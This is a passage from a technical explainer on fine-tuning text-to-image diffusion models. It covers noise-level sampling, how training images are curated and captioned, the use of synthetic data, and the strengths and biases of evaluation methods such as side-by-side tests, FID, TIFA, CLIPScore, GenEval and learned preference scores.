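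The training loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. Startsev and colleagues used 128 prompts to choose among checkpoints and decide when to stop, then tested the chosen models on 500 different prompts. Using different prompts for the test matters because a checkpoint chosen for doing well on certain prompts will look better on those prompts than it really is.

LongCat-Image's developers tracked the loss on held-out images, along with automatic scores for prompt following, attractiveness and legible text. These measures were useful during pre-training but became much less sensitive in the later stages, when the model already scored well on them. Those stages are also when a developer most needs to notice small changes, so someone has to look at the images.

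### Which noise levels to train on

The program also chooses a noise level, t, for each training image. Esser and colleagues argue that the middle levels are the hardest, because the best prediction at t = 1 relies on a plain average of the images, and at t = 0 on a plain average of the noise. They therefore drew t from a logit-normal distribution, which favours the middle. The program draws a number u from a bell curve and converts it with t = 1 / (1 + e^−u), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In their comparison of 61 training formulas, the standard version of this method ranked first on average, well ahead of uniform sampling, which makes all levels equally likely. They trained those models from scratch, so the result concerns pre-training.

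Swift-Image's developers used logit-normal sampling in pre-training and switched to uniform sampling for SFT. They reasoned that at medium noise the model learns the overall structure of an image, which it already knows by then, while uniform sampling spreads the training over all noise levels and strengthens fine texture. At a noise level of t = 0.05, the outline of a kitchen is already visible, and the network can only improve details such as the grain of the worktop. Standard logit-normal sampling draws a level below 0.1 about 1.4 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for uniform sampling, so these levels get about seven times as much training after the switch. LongCat-Image's developers had made the same change in 2025 for the same reason. Neither team supports the choice with a direct comparison, so it's hard to tell how much it contributed.

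Sampling some noise levels more often is equivalent to giving them a larger weight in the loss. Esser and colleagues note that this weighting doesn't change the best possible solution, though it may change the path toward it. A perfectly flexible network with unlimited training would reach the same solution with or without it. But SFT is short and real networks have limited capacity, so the choice of noise levels can still affect the result.

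Some approaches compromise between the two methods. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) draws 90 per cent of its noise levels from a logit-normal distribution and 10 per cent uniformly, so that the highest and lowest levels get some training. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) proposes using more noise for data that teaches large-scale structure and less for data that teaches fine detail.

### What the loss leaves out

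The plain denoising loss compares the network's predictions with images the developer supplied and does not evaluate images the model has generated. If the model tends to draw hands with six fingers, fine-tuning on photographs of good hands should make five fingers more likely, but the loss does not identify the sixth finger as the mistake.

The squared error also gives no extra weight to the differences people care about most. An extra finger takes up a small part of the image, so it may add less to the error than a slight mistake in the colour of a large wall, although most people would mind the finger far more. Swift-Image's developers write that supervised training doesn't fully capture preferences such as coherent composition and overall attractiveness.

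Developers can use some information about faults indirectly. Swift-Image's team looked for repeated failures in its tests, then found or made more training images of those subjects and showed them to the model more often. The new images still show the model only what to draw, not what to avoid. Weights of zero or more don't solve this problem, because a picture weighted 0.2 still moves the model slightly toward producing similar pictures, and one weighted zero has no influence.

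Training pushes the model away from a picture only if the picture's weight is negative. Xue and colleagues subtract a baseline from each generated image's reward, so images with rewards below the baseline get negative weights. Negative weights can push the model too far. In the toy world, with a weight of 1 on vivid pictures and −0.2 on dull ones, the best guess at full noise is +2.75, far beyond any picture in the data. With −0.5 on the dull ones, the loss has no lowest point, and training would push the guess upward without limit.

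## How is the fine-tuning data chosen and captioned?

The denoising loss trains a model to produce images like those the developer supplies, so the choice of images largely decides which goal SFT serves. Two teams have described in detail how they chose theirs. Dai and colleagues at Meta selected the images for Emu in 2023, and Startsev and colleagues at Yandex, a Russian technology company, built the Alchemist data set in 2025 and released it publicly. Both teams started with billions of images and kept a few thousand.

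| Stage | Emu | Alchemist |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | Billions | About 10 billion |
| After basic automatic filters | A few hundred million | About 1 billion |
| After finer automatic filters | 200,000 | About 300 million |
| After general annotators | 20,000 | No such stage |
| Final set | 2,000, chosen by specialists | 3,350, chosen by a diffusion model's scores |

### From billions of images to a few thousand

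For Emu, the basic filters removed pictures that were offensive, had a low predicted attractiveness score, had a lot of text on them, or didn't match their captions. The team then filtered by size and shape, and used a classifier to balance subjects such as portraits, food, animals, landscapes and cars. Signals such as the number of likes helped reduce the set to 200,000 pictures.

General annotators trained for the job cut the pool to 20,000 images. They aimed for recall, keeping nearly all the excellent images even if some weaker ones stayed in. Specialists who knew the principles of photography then aimed for precision, keeping only the very best. They had to consider whether a picture told a compelling story, whether the photographer could have taken it much better, and whether it was among the best photos they had ever seen of that subject.

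People made the final choice, but they saw only a small fraction of the pool. If the pool held two billion images, the automatic filters kept one in 10,000, and the annotators kept one in 100 of those. Specialists may never have seen a striking picture that had no likes online.

Startsev and colleagues ignored the captions while selecting images, because a model could write new ones later. They removed sexual and otherwise unsuitable content, and images with an area of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels or less. They then used simple classifiers to reject images with watermarks, motion blur, visible compression damage or very little appeal. Finally, they grouped near-identical images and kept the best one from each group.

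A model that estimates technical image quality narrowed Alchemist's candidate pool to 300 million images. The team chose the model's threshold partly to avoid a bias toward architecture and interiors, since a filter for technical quality can also change which subjects the set covers.

### Scoring images with a diffusion model

Startsev and colleagues narrowed 300 million images to 3,350, looking for pictures that combined attractiveness, good colour balance and plenty of detail. They found that existing quality models often missed this combination, so their method relies instead on cross-attention, the part of a diffusion model that connects the words of a prompt to regions of the image. For each word, each cross-attention layer produces a map of numbers, which are larger where the word is more strongly connected to that part of the image.

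The scoring works as follows:

1. People score 1,000 calibration images by hand, and the team forms a higher-quality and a lower-quality group from them.
2. The program gives each image to a pre-trained diffusion model at a noise level of t = 0.25, with a fixed prompt. The prompt is a list of descriptions, some favourable ("aesthetic", "high quality") and some not ("ugly", "pixelated").
3. For every combination of layer and word, the program reduces the map to a single number, its norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.
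4. The program compares every higher-quality calibration image with every lower-quality one. For each combination of layer and word, it counts how often the better image has the larger norm.
5. It keeps the K combinations with the highest counts.
6. The score of a new image is the sum of its norms for those K combinations. The program ranks all 300 million images by this score, and the team keeps the top ones.

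Suppose the map for "aesthetic" in one layer has only four values: 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Their squares add up to 0.25, so the norm is 0.5. Now suppose two better calibration images have norms of 0.5 and 0.7, and two worse ones have norms of 0.3 and 0.6. The better image has the larger norm in three of the four possible pairs. If the combination were unrelated to quality, this would happen in about half of the pairs, so the result is weak evidence, given so few images, that the combination is useful.

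The noise level is a compromise between too little noise, which leaves the image nearly complete and so gives the prompt little influence, and too much, which makes the maps mostly reflect the noise.

Whether a word helps an image's score depends on how it divided the calibration images, not on its meaning. A combination that includes "cinematic" could enter the sum if good pictures produced larger norms for it, and so could one that includes "ugly". The taste in Alchemist therefore comes mainly from the people who scored those 1,000 images, and their judgements helped to rank about 300,000 others.

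To test whether the scorer was worth using, the team built a second set of the same size with public models that rate complexity, attractiveness and technical quality. They fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on each set, and people compared the results. Depending on the version, people preferred the model fine-tuned on Alchemist in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons for prompt following, 62 to 79 per cent for freedom from defects, and only 46 to 63 per cent for attractiveness.

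This pattern is strange for a scorer designed to find beautiful pictures. Startsev and colleagues suggest that the strict thresholds on the public models distorted the mix of subjects, which hurt prompt following, and that the complexity model favoured overcrowded images, which led to more defects. They also argue that existing classifiers can't reliably tell average pictures from outstanding ones, but that weakness should have produced a larger gap in attractiveness. The test also changed both the type of scorer and its training data. The diffusion scorer was calibrated on 1,000 images made for this purpose, while the public models were trained on data sets made for other purposes. Training an ordinary classifier on the same 1,000 images would be a better test of whether cross-attention itself helps.

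### How a goal becomes a selection rule

Annotators can't apply a goal like "attractive pictures" consistently until someone decides what counts as attractive. Emu's guideline for photorealistic images sets standards for composition, lighting, colour and background. For example, the subject should not sit awkwardly on one side of the frame, light should come from an angle, and the background should be uncluttered without being dull.

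Under the colour rule, annotators should choose images with vibrant colours and strong contrast, and avoid monochrome images and images in which one colour dominates the frame. This excludes black-and-white photography and probably many pictures of snowfields, fog and desert. Unless the captions mention colour, the model learns to produce vivid images by default.

How much of Emu's look comes from this rule is unknown, because Dai and colleagues also changed a training setting called noise offset. They raised it from 0.02 at the end of pre-training to 0.1 during fine-tuning, which they say helps the model produce high-contrast images. Their tests of the data varied the number of images but not the guideline, so the results don't show how much of any added vividness came from the choice of photographs.

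Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their selection criterion is "subjective and culturally dependent", and expect the same method to work for other tastes. The two teams' rules already differ. Emu's annotators looked for uncluttered backgrounds, while Startsev and colleagues looked for rich detail for Alchemist and excluded minimal images because they added little to the model's quality.

Automatic scorers also favour certain styles. In the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, the ERNIE Team checked three public models that predict attractiveness. LAION-Aesthetic gave high scores to anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated images. ArtiMuse and UniPercept strongly favoured black-and-white photographs, which Emu's annotators were told to avoid. Two developers who both report that they "filtered for aesthetics" could therefore end up with very different pictures.

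The ERNIE Team trained its own scorer, partly because of these biases. Its annotators saw two images at a time and chose the more pleasing one, since scores out of ten tend to drift as an annotator gets tired or used to better pictures. The team ran the comparisons as a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs images with similar win-loss records so far. This gives a reliable ranking with far fewer comparisons than random pairing. Each annotator completed a separate tournament because annotators' standards conflicted when they shared one.

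Candidates also had to pass a test of aesthetic judgement, because the team found that training alone couldn't reliably improve it. On 1,000 test images, the finished scorer's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.29 for LAION-Aesthetic.

Those figures warrant some caution because the ERNIE Team built both the scorer and the test, and used the same annotation method for both. The team criticises older tests for leaning toward Western photographic traditions and polished professional work. Its own test has a more realistic mix of images, but the annotators came from art, design and photography backgrounds, many of them at Chinese art schools, so a high score still means agreement with one group of trained people. Users without that training might rank the same pictures differently.

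### Starting from what users ask for

Emu's approach spread to other companies. *DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple model that underwent SFT on a curated subset, chosen similarly to Emu's, before training with a reward model. Newer systems often have goals beyond attractiveness, which changes how their developers gather data.

For pre-training, the ERNIE Team starts with a huge collection of images and sorts them into 10,000 categories. For SFT, it works in the opposite order. It first decides which uses matter most, such as posters, game screenshots, portraits, photographs of objects, and anime, and then collects high-quality images in a consistent style for each. This ensures that the SFT data covers every chosen use. A large web collection might contain few excellent game screenshots, and selecting images from it by overall beauty could easily favor landscapes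 and leave those screenshots out.

This method ties the data more closely to what users want if the developer has judged their needs correctly. Users who want something that isn't on the list, such as botanical diagrams, have to rely on pre-training and whatever carries over from the posters.

*SeFi-Image* (2026), a report on a family of models with one to five billion weights, describes SFT on about 650,000 images. These came from public data, a set of 200,000 images containing Chinese text, and the SeFi Team's own collection of attractive pictures. The team used vision-language models, which take in images and write text about them, for much of the work that Meta had given to people.

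For each image, a vision-language model recorded the subject, any readable text, watermarks and unsafe content. The team also used such models to score images from 1 to 5 on several qualities:

- attractiveness, technical quality and composition
- how clear the subject is
- "captionability", meaning how objectively and faithfully someone could describe the image
- overall value for training
- visible defects and political sensitivity, for which lower scores are better

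An image had to pass minimum thresholds on the main qualities. Fixed rules also excluded images with pornography, severe violence, watermarks, heavy blur, unreadable important text or politically sensitive content. The team kept some images to add diversity or represent a particular style or text layout, so that the set would not contain only the most typical good pictures.

Some goals in the rubric have nothing to do with how good a picture looks. A sharp, well-composed photograph of a demonstration could fail for political sensitivity alone, and what counts as sensitive depends on the country and on who writes the rule. Choosing pictures that are easy to caption should give the model cleaner examples, but it may also remove pictures that some people like for being ambiguous or abstract.

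### Why the sets differ so much in size

SeFi-Image's fine-tuning set is about 325 times as large as Emu's, and NextStep-1's set of five million examples is 2,500 times as large. The sizes differ partly because some developers want to change more things than others. If a model can already draw beautiful pictures and only needs to do so more reliably, as Dai and colleagues believe, a few thousand examples may be enough. Drawing Chinese text takes more, because thousands of characters are in common use and the model needs examples of them in many fonts and layouts. Almost a third of SeFi-Image's set is for Chinese text.

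Selecting images by hand is also slow. Emu's general annotators had to judge 200,000 images to leave 20,000 for the specialists. With the same rejection rates at both stages, a final set of 650,000 would have required them to judge 65 million. Automatic scoring makes sets of that size possible, but it replaces the specialists' judgement with a model's scores. Some teams' SFT sets also look larger because they include data that others would assign to continued training.

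The best pictures are rare, so a developer who keeps adding images eventually has to accept worse ones, even when the labour is free. Startsev and colleagues kept only 3,350 of 300 million images because the stricter selection did better in their tests.

Training on a small set can still be long because the pictures are repeated. Emu's fine-tuning used batches of 64 images for up to 15,000 steps, or at most 960,000 images counting repeats, so the model could have processed each of the 2,000 pictures up to 480 times. Startsev and colleagues fine-tuned the SDXL version of Stable Diffusion for 10,000 steps of 80 images, so each Alchemist picture was used about 240 times. Any flaw or peculiarity in one of these pictures is therefore repeated far more often than it would be in a set of several million.

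### Writing the captions

Dai and colleagues wrote captions by hand for all 2,000 images used to fine-tune Emu. They suspect that this is why fine-tuning also improved prompt following, since the pre-training captions were often inaccurate. They didn't test this by fine-tuning on the same images with the original captions, so the images themselves could also have caused the improvement.

Writing captions by hand becomes impractical for larger sets. At two minutes per caption, 2,000 captions take about 67 hours, while 650,000 take more than 21,000 hours, or over ten years of full-time work for one person. Alchemist, ERNIE-Image and SeFi-Image all use captions written by models.

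The best caption length seems to depend on the stage of training. *Lens* (2026) compares three small models that differed in their pre-training captions. The one trained on dense captions, which describe an image in detail, did best on a test of whether objects match the prompt, plausibly because a long caption describes more of each picture. For SFT, however, Startsev and colleagues found in preliminary studies that moderately descriptive captions, written like users' prompts, worked better than exhaustive ones. By then the model can already depict most things, and has to learn to respond to the short requests it will receive.

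The ERNIE Team captions each image in several styles. One vision-language model writes a structured caption, and a larger one rewrites it as keywords, an ordinary request, an instruction or a detailed specification. The same photograph might appear in training with "farmhouse kitchen, oak, morning light" and also with "Please make a picture of a cosy country kitchen". The team says this makes the model more robust to different writing styles and reduces biases from the captioning model. SeFi-Image's developers similarly train with short captions, long captions and lists of tags, in both Chinese and English.

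The SeFi Team's published instructions to its captioning model show how captions can support or weaken a design goal. Captions must mention anything abnormal or broken in a picture, such as a table with three legs. This helps with a goal like AWS's for "typical" objects, but only if the captioning model detects the missing leg.

The instructions also forbid praise for the picture, so the model should learn to make attractive images by default. But they call for the tags to include visual quality, so training on tags may make part of the improvement depend on words such as "high quality" that many users won't write.

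Model-written captions can lose information that the original text had. The SeFi Team tells its captioner not to guess a person's identity or a product's brand without clear evidence in the picture. This avoids false statements, but a web caption might correctly name a little-known building or designer that a captioning model can't recognise. Mixing original and model-written captions preserves some of these names. In pre-training, Chen and colleagues used one original caption for every nine written by a model. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes choosing between the original text and one of five model-written captions with equal probability, which improved prompt following and image quality.

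For image editing, a model needs the original picture and an instruction as well as a caption of the finished picture. *STBridge* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model both to produce the edited image and to describe it. The description covers the change, the resulting scene and what should stay the same. For example, an instruction to paint a bicycle red doesn't cover its black tyres, so the target description has to make clear that they stay black.

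### Training on another model's pictures

Developers can also make images instead of collecting them, sometimes using only ordinary software. The SeFi Team produced 28 million pre-training images by placing text on simple backgrounds and layouts, so the captions matched the text exactly. In later stages, including SFT, it used natural images containing text to teach the model to draw lettering in realistic settings.

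Other synthetic sets consist of images made by existing generators. *Fine-T2I* (2026) describes a public fine-tuning set with 6,145,693 generated images and a smaller number of real ones. Language models wrote the prompts, the developers removed those that were too similar to each other, and a prompt enhancer wrote a more detailed version of each remaining prompt. Diffusion models from other developers then generated images for both versions, and the team filtered out images that looked poor or didn't match their prompts.

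This method lets a developer produce any number of pictures of any subject the generator can draw, and each picture comes with a prompt. If the real collection has few photographs of clay ovens, the developer can generate thousands of pictures of them.

But a model that learns from these pictures also learns the generator's defaults. If the generator puts a marble island in nearly every kitchen, the fine-tuned model will tend to do the same, even though its developer never chose marble islands. If the generator was fine-tuned on vivid photographs, its bias toward strong colour can pass to the new model as well. Filtering can remove some of these defaults, but it can't add kinds of kitchen that the generator never draws. The language model that wrote the prompts also influences the fine-tuned model, because the prompts determine which subjects the generator is asked to draw.

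*High-Resolution Image Synthesis via Next-Token Prediction* (2024) describes limiting synthetic images to about five per cent of the training data. The model's developers accepted slower training because they suspected that more synthetic data would make the outputs less varied. Their concern was about pre-training, and they didn't report a comparison with a larger share. The risk could be greater in SFT, where the data set is smaller and influences the final pictures more directly.

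A model trained on generated images can reflect the goals of several developers. The SeFi Team used Fine-T2I in its continued training, as part of a mixture of nine million images. If the team included all of Fine-T2I's generated images, they made up about two thirds of that mixture. The resulting model would then reflect the SeFi Team's goals, the choices of Fine-T2I's developers, and the goals of the companies whose models were used to generate the images.

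Even a set of supposedly real photographs may contain generated material. Some of Emu's 2,000 images were smaller than the model's output size, so Dai and colleagues enlarged them with another diffusion model, which generated some of the fine detail. Web collections now also contain many AI-generated pictures. The ERNIE Team found that LAION-Aesthetic gives such pictures unusually high scores, so a developer who uses it to select images from these collections could unintentionally train on other companies' outputs.

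## How is an image model tested against a design goal?

After fine-tuning, the developer needs to find out whether the new weights produce images closer to the goal than the old ones did. The common tests score images in very different ways, so a test that suits one goal can be useless for another.

| Test | What it computes | Goals it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side test | Share of choices that people make in a model's favour | Visual appeal, prompt following or fidelity, depending on the question |
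| Fréchet distance | Gap between a set of generated images and a reference set | Realism and variety across the whole set |
| CLIPScore | Similarity between an image and its prompt | Broad match to the prompt |
| Question-answering score | Correct answers to questions about the image | Detailed prompt following |
| Object-detector check | Share of images with the right objects, numbers, colours and positions | Prompt following for simple scenes |
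| Learned preference score | Prediction of which image people would choose | A mixture of appeal and prompt following |
| Vision-language model as judge | Ratings or answers that follow written instructions | Whatever the instructions describe, with varying accuracy |

### Asking people

In a side-by-side test, people see two images for the same prompt, one from each model, and choose the better one. The test should hide the models' names and vary the order, since people may favour a brand they know or the picture on the left. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine several reference images, describes both precautions in its human study.

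The wording of the question raters are asked determines which goal the test measures. If they are asked "Which do you prefer?", each rater decides how much weight to give visual appeal, prompt following and fidelity. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) needed to know only whether each image matched its prompt. They also asked whether the objects were well formed, to help raters keep the two judgements separate.

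Several people usually judge each image or pair, because individual raters differ and make mistakes. Kamath and colleagues used three raters per image and took the majority vote. All three agreed on 85 per cent of the images, but the prompts were simple and had checkable answers. Raters would probably agree less often about which of two attractive kitchens looks better.

Taking a majority vote among raters reduces noise, but it also exaggerates their preference. Suppose each rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the new model on any prompt. The expected win rate is 60 per cent with one rater per prompt, 65 per cent with a majority vote of three, and 68 per cent with a majority vote of five, although the images are the same. Two developers' win rates are therefore comparable only if they used the same number of raters and the same voting rule.

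People can also misjudge one property because of another. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 participants rank sets of four faces, which the participants believed were all AI-generated. Half the faces were photographs of real people, which should differ little in fidelity. Participants tended to rank the real faces they found more attractive above the others, even when asked about "image fidelity/quality", and did so more strongly when asked for their aesthetic preference. This does little harm if the goal is visual appeal, but it distorts a test of fidelity.

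Mannering and colleagues also used these choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, which public leaderboards often calculate from wins and losses. Attractive generated faces led less attractive real ones by about 124 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67 per cent. When the real faces were more attractive, they led only narrowly.

### What to do with ties

Many side-by-side tests let raters call a tie. Suppose the fine-tuned model wins on 200 of 500 prompts, the base model wins on 150, and raters call a tie on the other 150. The developer can report this result in at least four ways.

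| Counting method | Calculation | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of all prompts | 200 / 500 | 40% | 30% |
| A tie counts as half a win | (200 + 75) / 500 | 55% | 45% |
| Ties left out | 200 / 350 | 57% | 43% |
| Wins and ties together | (200 + 150) / 500 | 70% | 60% |

All four figures are correct, but "as good or better in 70 per cent of cases" suggests a large lead unless the reader also knows that the base model scores 60 per cent by the same method. Publishing the three raw counts avoids the problem. When three raters can each choose either model or call a tie, they may split three ways, so the developer needs a rule for such splits before seeing the results.

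A binomial test estimates how easily chance could produce the result. If the models were equally good, each of the 350 prompts with a winner would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 200 to 150, in either direction, would occur about 0.9 per cent of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. With only 100 prompts and the same percentages, the split would be 40 to 30, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 28 per cent of the time.

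The significance test should treat each prompt, not each vote, as one observation. Three raters who judge the same pair see the same images, which may be unusually good or bad for the models that made them, so 1,500 votes on 500 pairs carry less information than votes on 1,500 separate pairs. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. With 50,000 prompts, a win rate of 51 per cent would easily be significant, although few users would notice the improvement.

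### Comparing whole sets of images

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a reference set, usually of real photographs. A network called Inception-v3 converts each image into a list of features, which are numbers describing its visual content. A program then computes the average of each feature and how the features vary together, and measures the gap between the two sets:

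FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the lists of averages, and C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices, which record the variation. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A lower distance is better.

In the toy example, where dull pictures count as −1 and vivid ones as +1, the pre-training set has an average of −0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.92. A base model that reproduces this mixture is at distance zero from it. After fine-tuning, every output is vivid, exactly as the developer wanted, so the average is +1 and the standard deviation is zero. The distance from the pre-training pictures is now 1.4² + 0.92², or about 2.8, which is a worse score than the base model's.

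If the developer used only vivid pictures as the reference, the results would reverse, to 2.8 for the base model and zero for the fine-tuned one. Fréchet distance therefore measures progress toward a goal only if the reference set represents that goal. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) points out that the distance also ignores prompts. A model that drew excellent beaches for kitchen prompts and excellent kitchens for beach prompts could still get a perfect score.

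### Two red cups left of a blue plate

A test of prompt following has to compare each image with its own prompt. If the prompt is "two red cups left of a blue plate" and the model draws three red cups there, the colors and positions are right but the number of cups is wrong.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, break the prompt into elements and have a language model write two questions about each. One has the answer "yes" if the image is right, and the other has the element itself as its answer. For this prompt, the list might be:

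| Element | Yes-or-no question | Other question | Answers for this image |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | Are there two cups? | How many cups are there? | Both wrong |
| red | Are the cups red? | What colour are the cups? | Both right |
| cups | Are there cups? | Which objects are red? | Both right |
| left of | Are the cups left of the plate? | Are the cups left or right of the plate? | Both right |
| blue | Is the plate blue? | What colour is the plate? | Both right |
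| plate | Is there a plate? | Which object is blue? | Both right |

A second language model answers the questions using only the prompt, and the program discards any question the two models disagree on. A visual question-answering model then answers the remaining questions using the image. The TIFA score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones, here 10 out of 12, or 0.83.

Whether 0.83 is a fair score depends on the goal. A shop that sells cups in pairs can't use the picture, which also fails AWS's first condition for an effective image, that it has the content the prompt requested. The score also depends on how many questions an error affects. If the model had drawn two red cups and no plate, the questions about the plate, its colour and its position would all fail, and the score would fall to 0.5.

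VQAScore tests the whole prompt with one question. In *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) ask a model whether the figure shows "two red cups left of a blue plate" and use the probability it gives to the answer "Yes" as the score. A score of 0.4 would indicate doubt about the image without identifying the extra cup as the reason. Lin and colleagues prefer a single question partly because automatically written questions can be nonsensical when a prompt is complicated.

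Kamath and colleagues combine the two ideas in Soft-TIFA, which uses one question per element and records the probability of the right answer. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for five of the elements here and 0.05 for the number of cups. The ordinary average is 0.80, which estimates how much of the prompt the image gets right. The geometric average (the sixth root of the product of the six probabilities) is 0.58, because one very low value pulls it down much further. On their prompts, the geometric version separated correct images from incorrect ones better than either TIFA or VQAScore.

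CLIPScore relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that convert an image and a text into lists of numbers and that learned to give matching pairs similar lists. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced the measure for judging captions of existing images, and researchers later applied it to generated ones. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula:

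CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity, 0)

The cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Suppose it is 0.32 for a correct picture of the cups, which gives a score of 0.80. The picture with three cups also contains red cups, a blue plate and the right layout, so its similarity could easily be 0.32 too. The extra red cup could even raise the similarity to 0.33, and the wrong picture would then score higher, at 0.825. These numbers are invented, but Hu and colleagues note that CLIP is poor at counting.

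CLIP also has trouble with word order. Lin and colleagues say its text encoder treats a sentence like a "bag of words", so it confuses a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. CLIPScore may therefore give an image nearly the same score for the prompt about cups as for "two blue cups left of a red plate".

Winoground is one test of this weakness. Each item has two images and two captions, and the score must match them correctly in both directions. Lin and colleagues report that people succeed on 85.5 per cent of the items, random guessing on 16.7 per cent, and CLIPScore on 7.8 per cent. These items are deliberately difficult. On more ordinary prompts, Hu and colleagues found a rank correlation with human judgement of 0.33 for CLIPScore and 0.60 for TIFA.

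### Object detectors and benchmark drift

GenEval, which Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 553 short prompts in six groups: one object, two objects, a number of objects, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours. Its evaluator works in steps:

1. An object detector finds and outlines the objects in the image.
2. The program checks that the requested objects are there and, for counting prompts, that the number is right.
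3. For position, it compares the centres of the boxes around the objects.
4. For colour, it cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose among the candidate colours.

An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt, so an image with three cups instead of two would score zero. The program averages the results within each group and then across the six groups. No GenEval prompt combines number, colour and position, so the prompt about cups and a plate would be harder than any in GenEval.

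In the original study, this method agreed with people on 83 per cent of images, while two people agreed with each other on 88 per cent. On counting, its agreement with people was 22 percentage points higher than CLIPScore's. The method could be trusted then, but it was tested on images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight generators and more than 23,000 human judgements. The percentages below are for the original prompts, without rewriting.

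| Generator | GenEval's score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | +3.1 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | +10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | +8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | +17.7 |

Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift. It arises because the generators have changed while the benchmark still uses the same detector and CLIP. The detector learned from photographs in which dining tables mostly appear from above with chairs or people around them, so it can fail to recognise a table that a newer model draws differently. The errors also affect the ranking, as GenEval ranks Gemini below Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people rank it first, just ahead of Qwen-Image.

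*EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval's evaluator had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. This audit used a model instead of people. It also didn't cover images that had passed, so it can't show how many of those should have failed.

Drift matters for fine-tuning because SFT deliberately changes how pictures look. If it teaches a model to draw tables from unusual angles in dramatic light, the detector could miss more of them. The developer might then conclude that fine-tuning had made the model worse at following prompts, when only the detector had become less accurate.

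Recent GenEval scores also do little to distinguish good models. *Lance* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a report on the ByteDance model of the same name, lists 0.90 for both Lance and TUNA, 0.89 for Mogao, 0.88 for BAGEL and 0.87 for Qwen-Image. With one image for each of the 553 prompts, the difference between two scores near 0.9 has a standard error (its typical size from chance alone) of almost two percentage points, so a gap of three points is weak evidence that one model is better. In Kamath and colleagues' study, prompt rewriting made a larger difference, raising Qwen-Image's GenEval score from 81.4 to 87.2. By human judgement, the four newest generators got about 95 per cent or more of the images right with rewritten prompts, so the benchmark is close to its ceiling.

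The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each. People judged at most 35.8 per cent of any generator's images to be completely correct. Its automatic score, Soft-TIFA, ranks the models in largely the same order as people do, but its scores are higher. For Gemini with the original prompts, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA gives 44.6, compared with 31.0 from people.

Newer judges can drift as well. Kamath and colleagues tried three generations of the Qwen vision-language model as the judge for VQAScore. Each agreed well with people about generators released before it and less well about later ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, possibly because an unfamiliar image style interferes less with answering a simple question about one object. Developers therefore need to recheck a benchmark against human judgments as generators improve, including when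 they use it to compare their own models.

### Scores that predict preference

Learned preference scores come from reward models that try to predict the result of a side-by-side test. During training, the model learns to give a higher number to whichever image people chose. A common formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

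With this formula, equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73 per cent. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) reports that ImageReward was trained on 137,000 expert comparisons, and version 2 of the Human Preference Score (HPS) on 798,000 human choices. PickScore, another widely used score, was trained on choices between two images.

What these scores measure depends on the instructions their raters received. Mannering and colleagues note that PickScore's raters clicked on the image they personally preferred. HPS's raters considered personal aesthetic appeal, match to the text and image quality together. ImageReward's instructions emphasised match to the text, fidelity and harmlessness. A developer whose goal is fidelity could therefore report a large gain on PickScore that comes mostly from prettier pictures.

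To find out what raises the scores, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 face images, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and scored the 16,000 results. Of the 40 attributes, "attractive" correlated most strongly with HPS version 2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and the newer HPSv3 (0.52). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30). The wording of ImageReward's instructions could explain the lower rank, but so could other differences between the data sets. Because editing can introduce defects, the team also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, where the correlation with attractiveness was still 0.35.

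This bias can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues prompted the model PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPS version 2.1 preference score. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while a separate model's estimate of the faces' attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. A developer who looked only at the preference score would record an improvement, even though the pictures matched the prompt less well. Subtracting the effect of attractiveness reduced its correlation with HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09 on one generator's images, but developers can only correct a bias this way after they have identified it.

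Preference scores are also poor measures of whether an image matches the details of a prompt. Lin and colleagues report Winoground scores of 12.8 per cent for ImageReward and 4.0 per cent for HPS version 2, both below random guessing.

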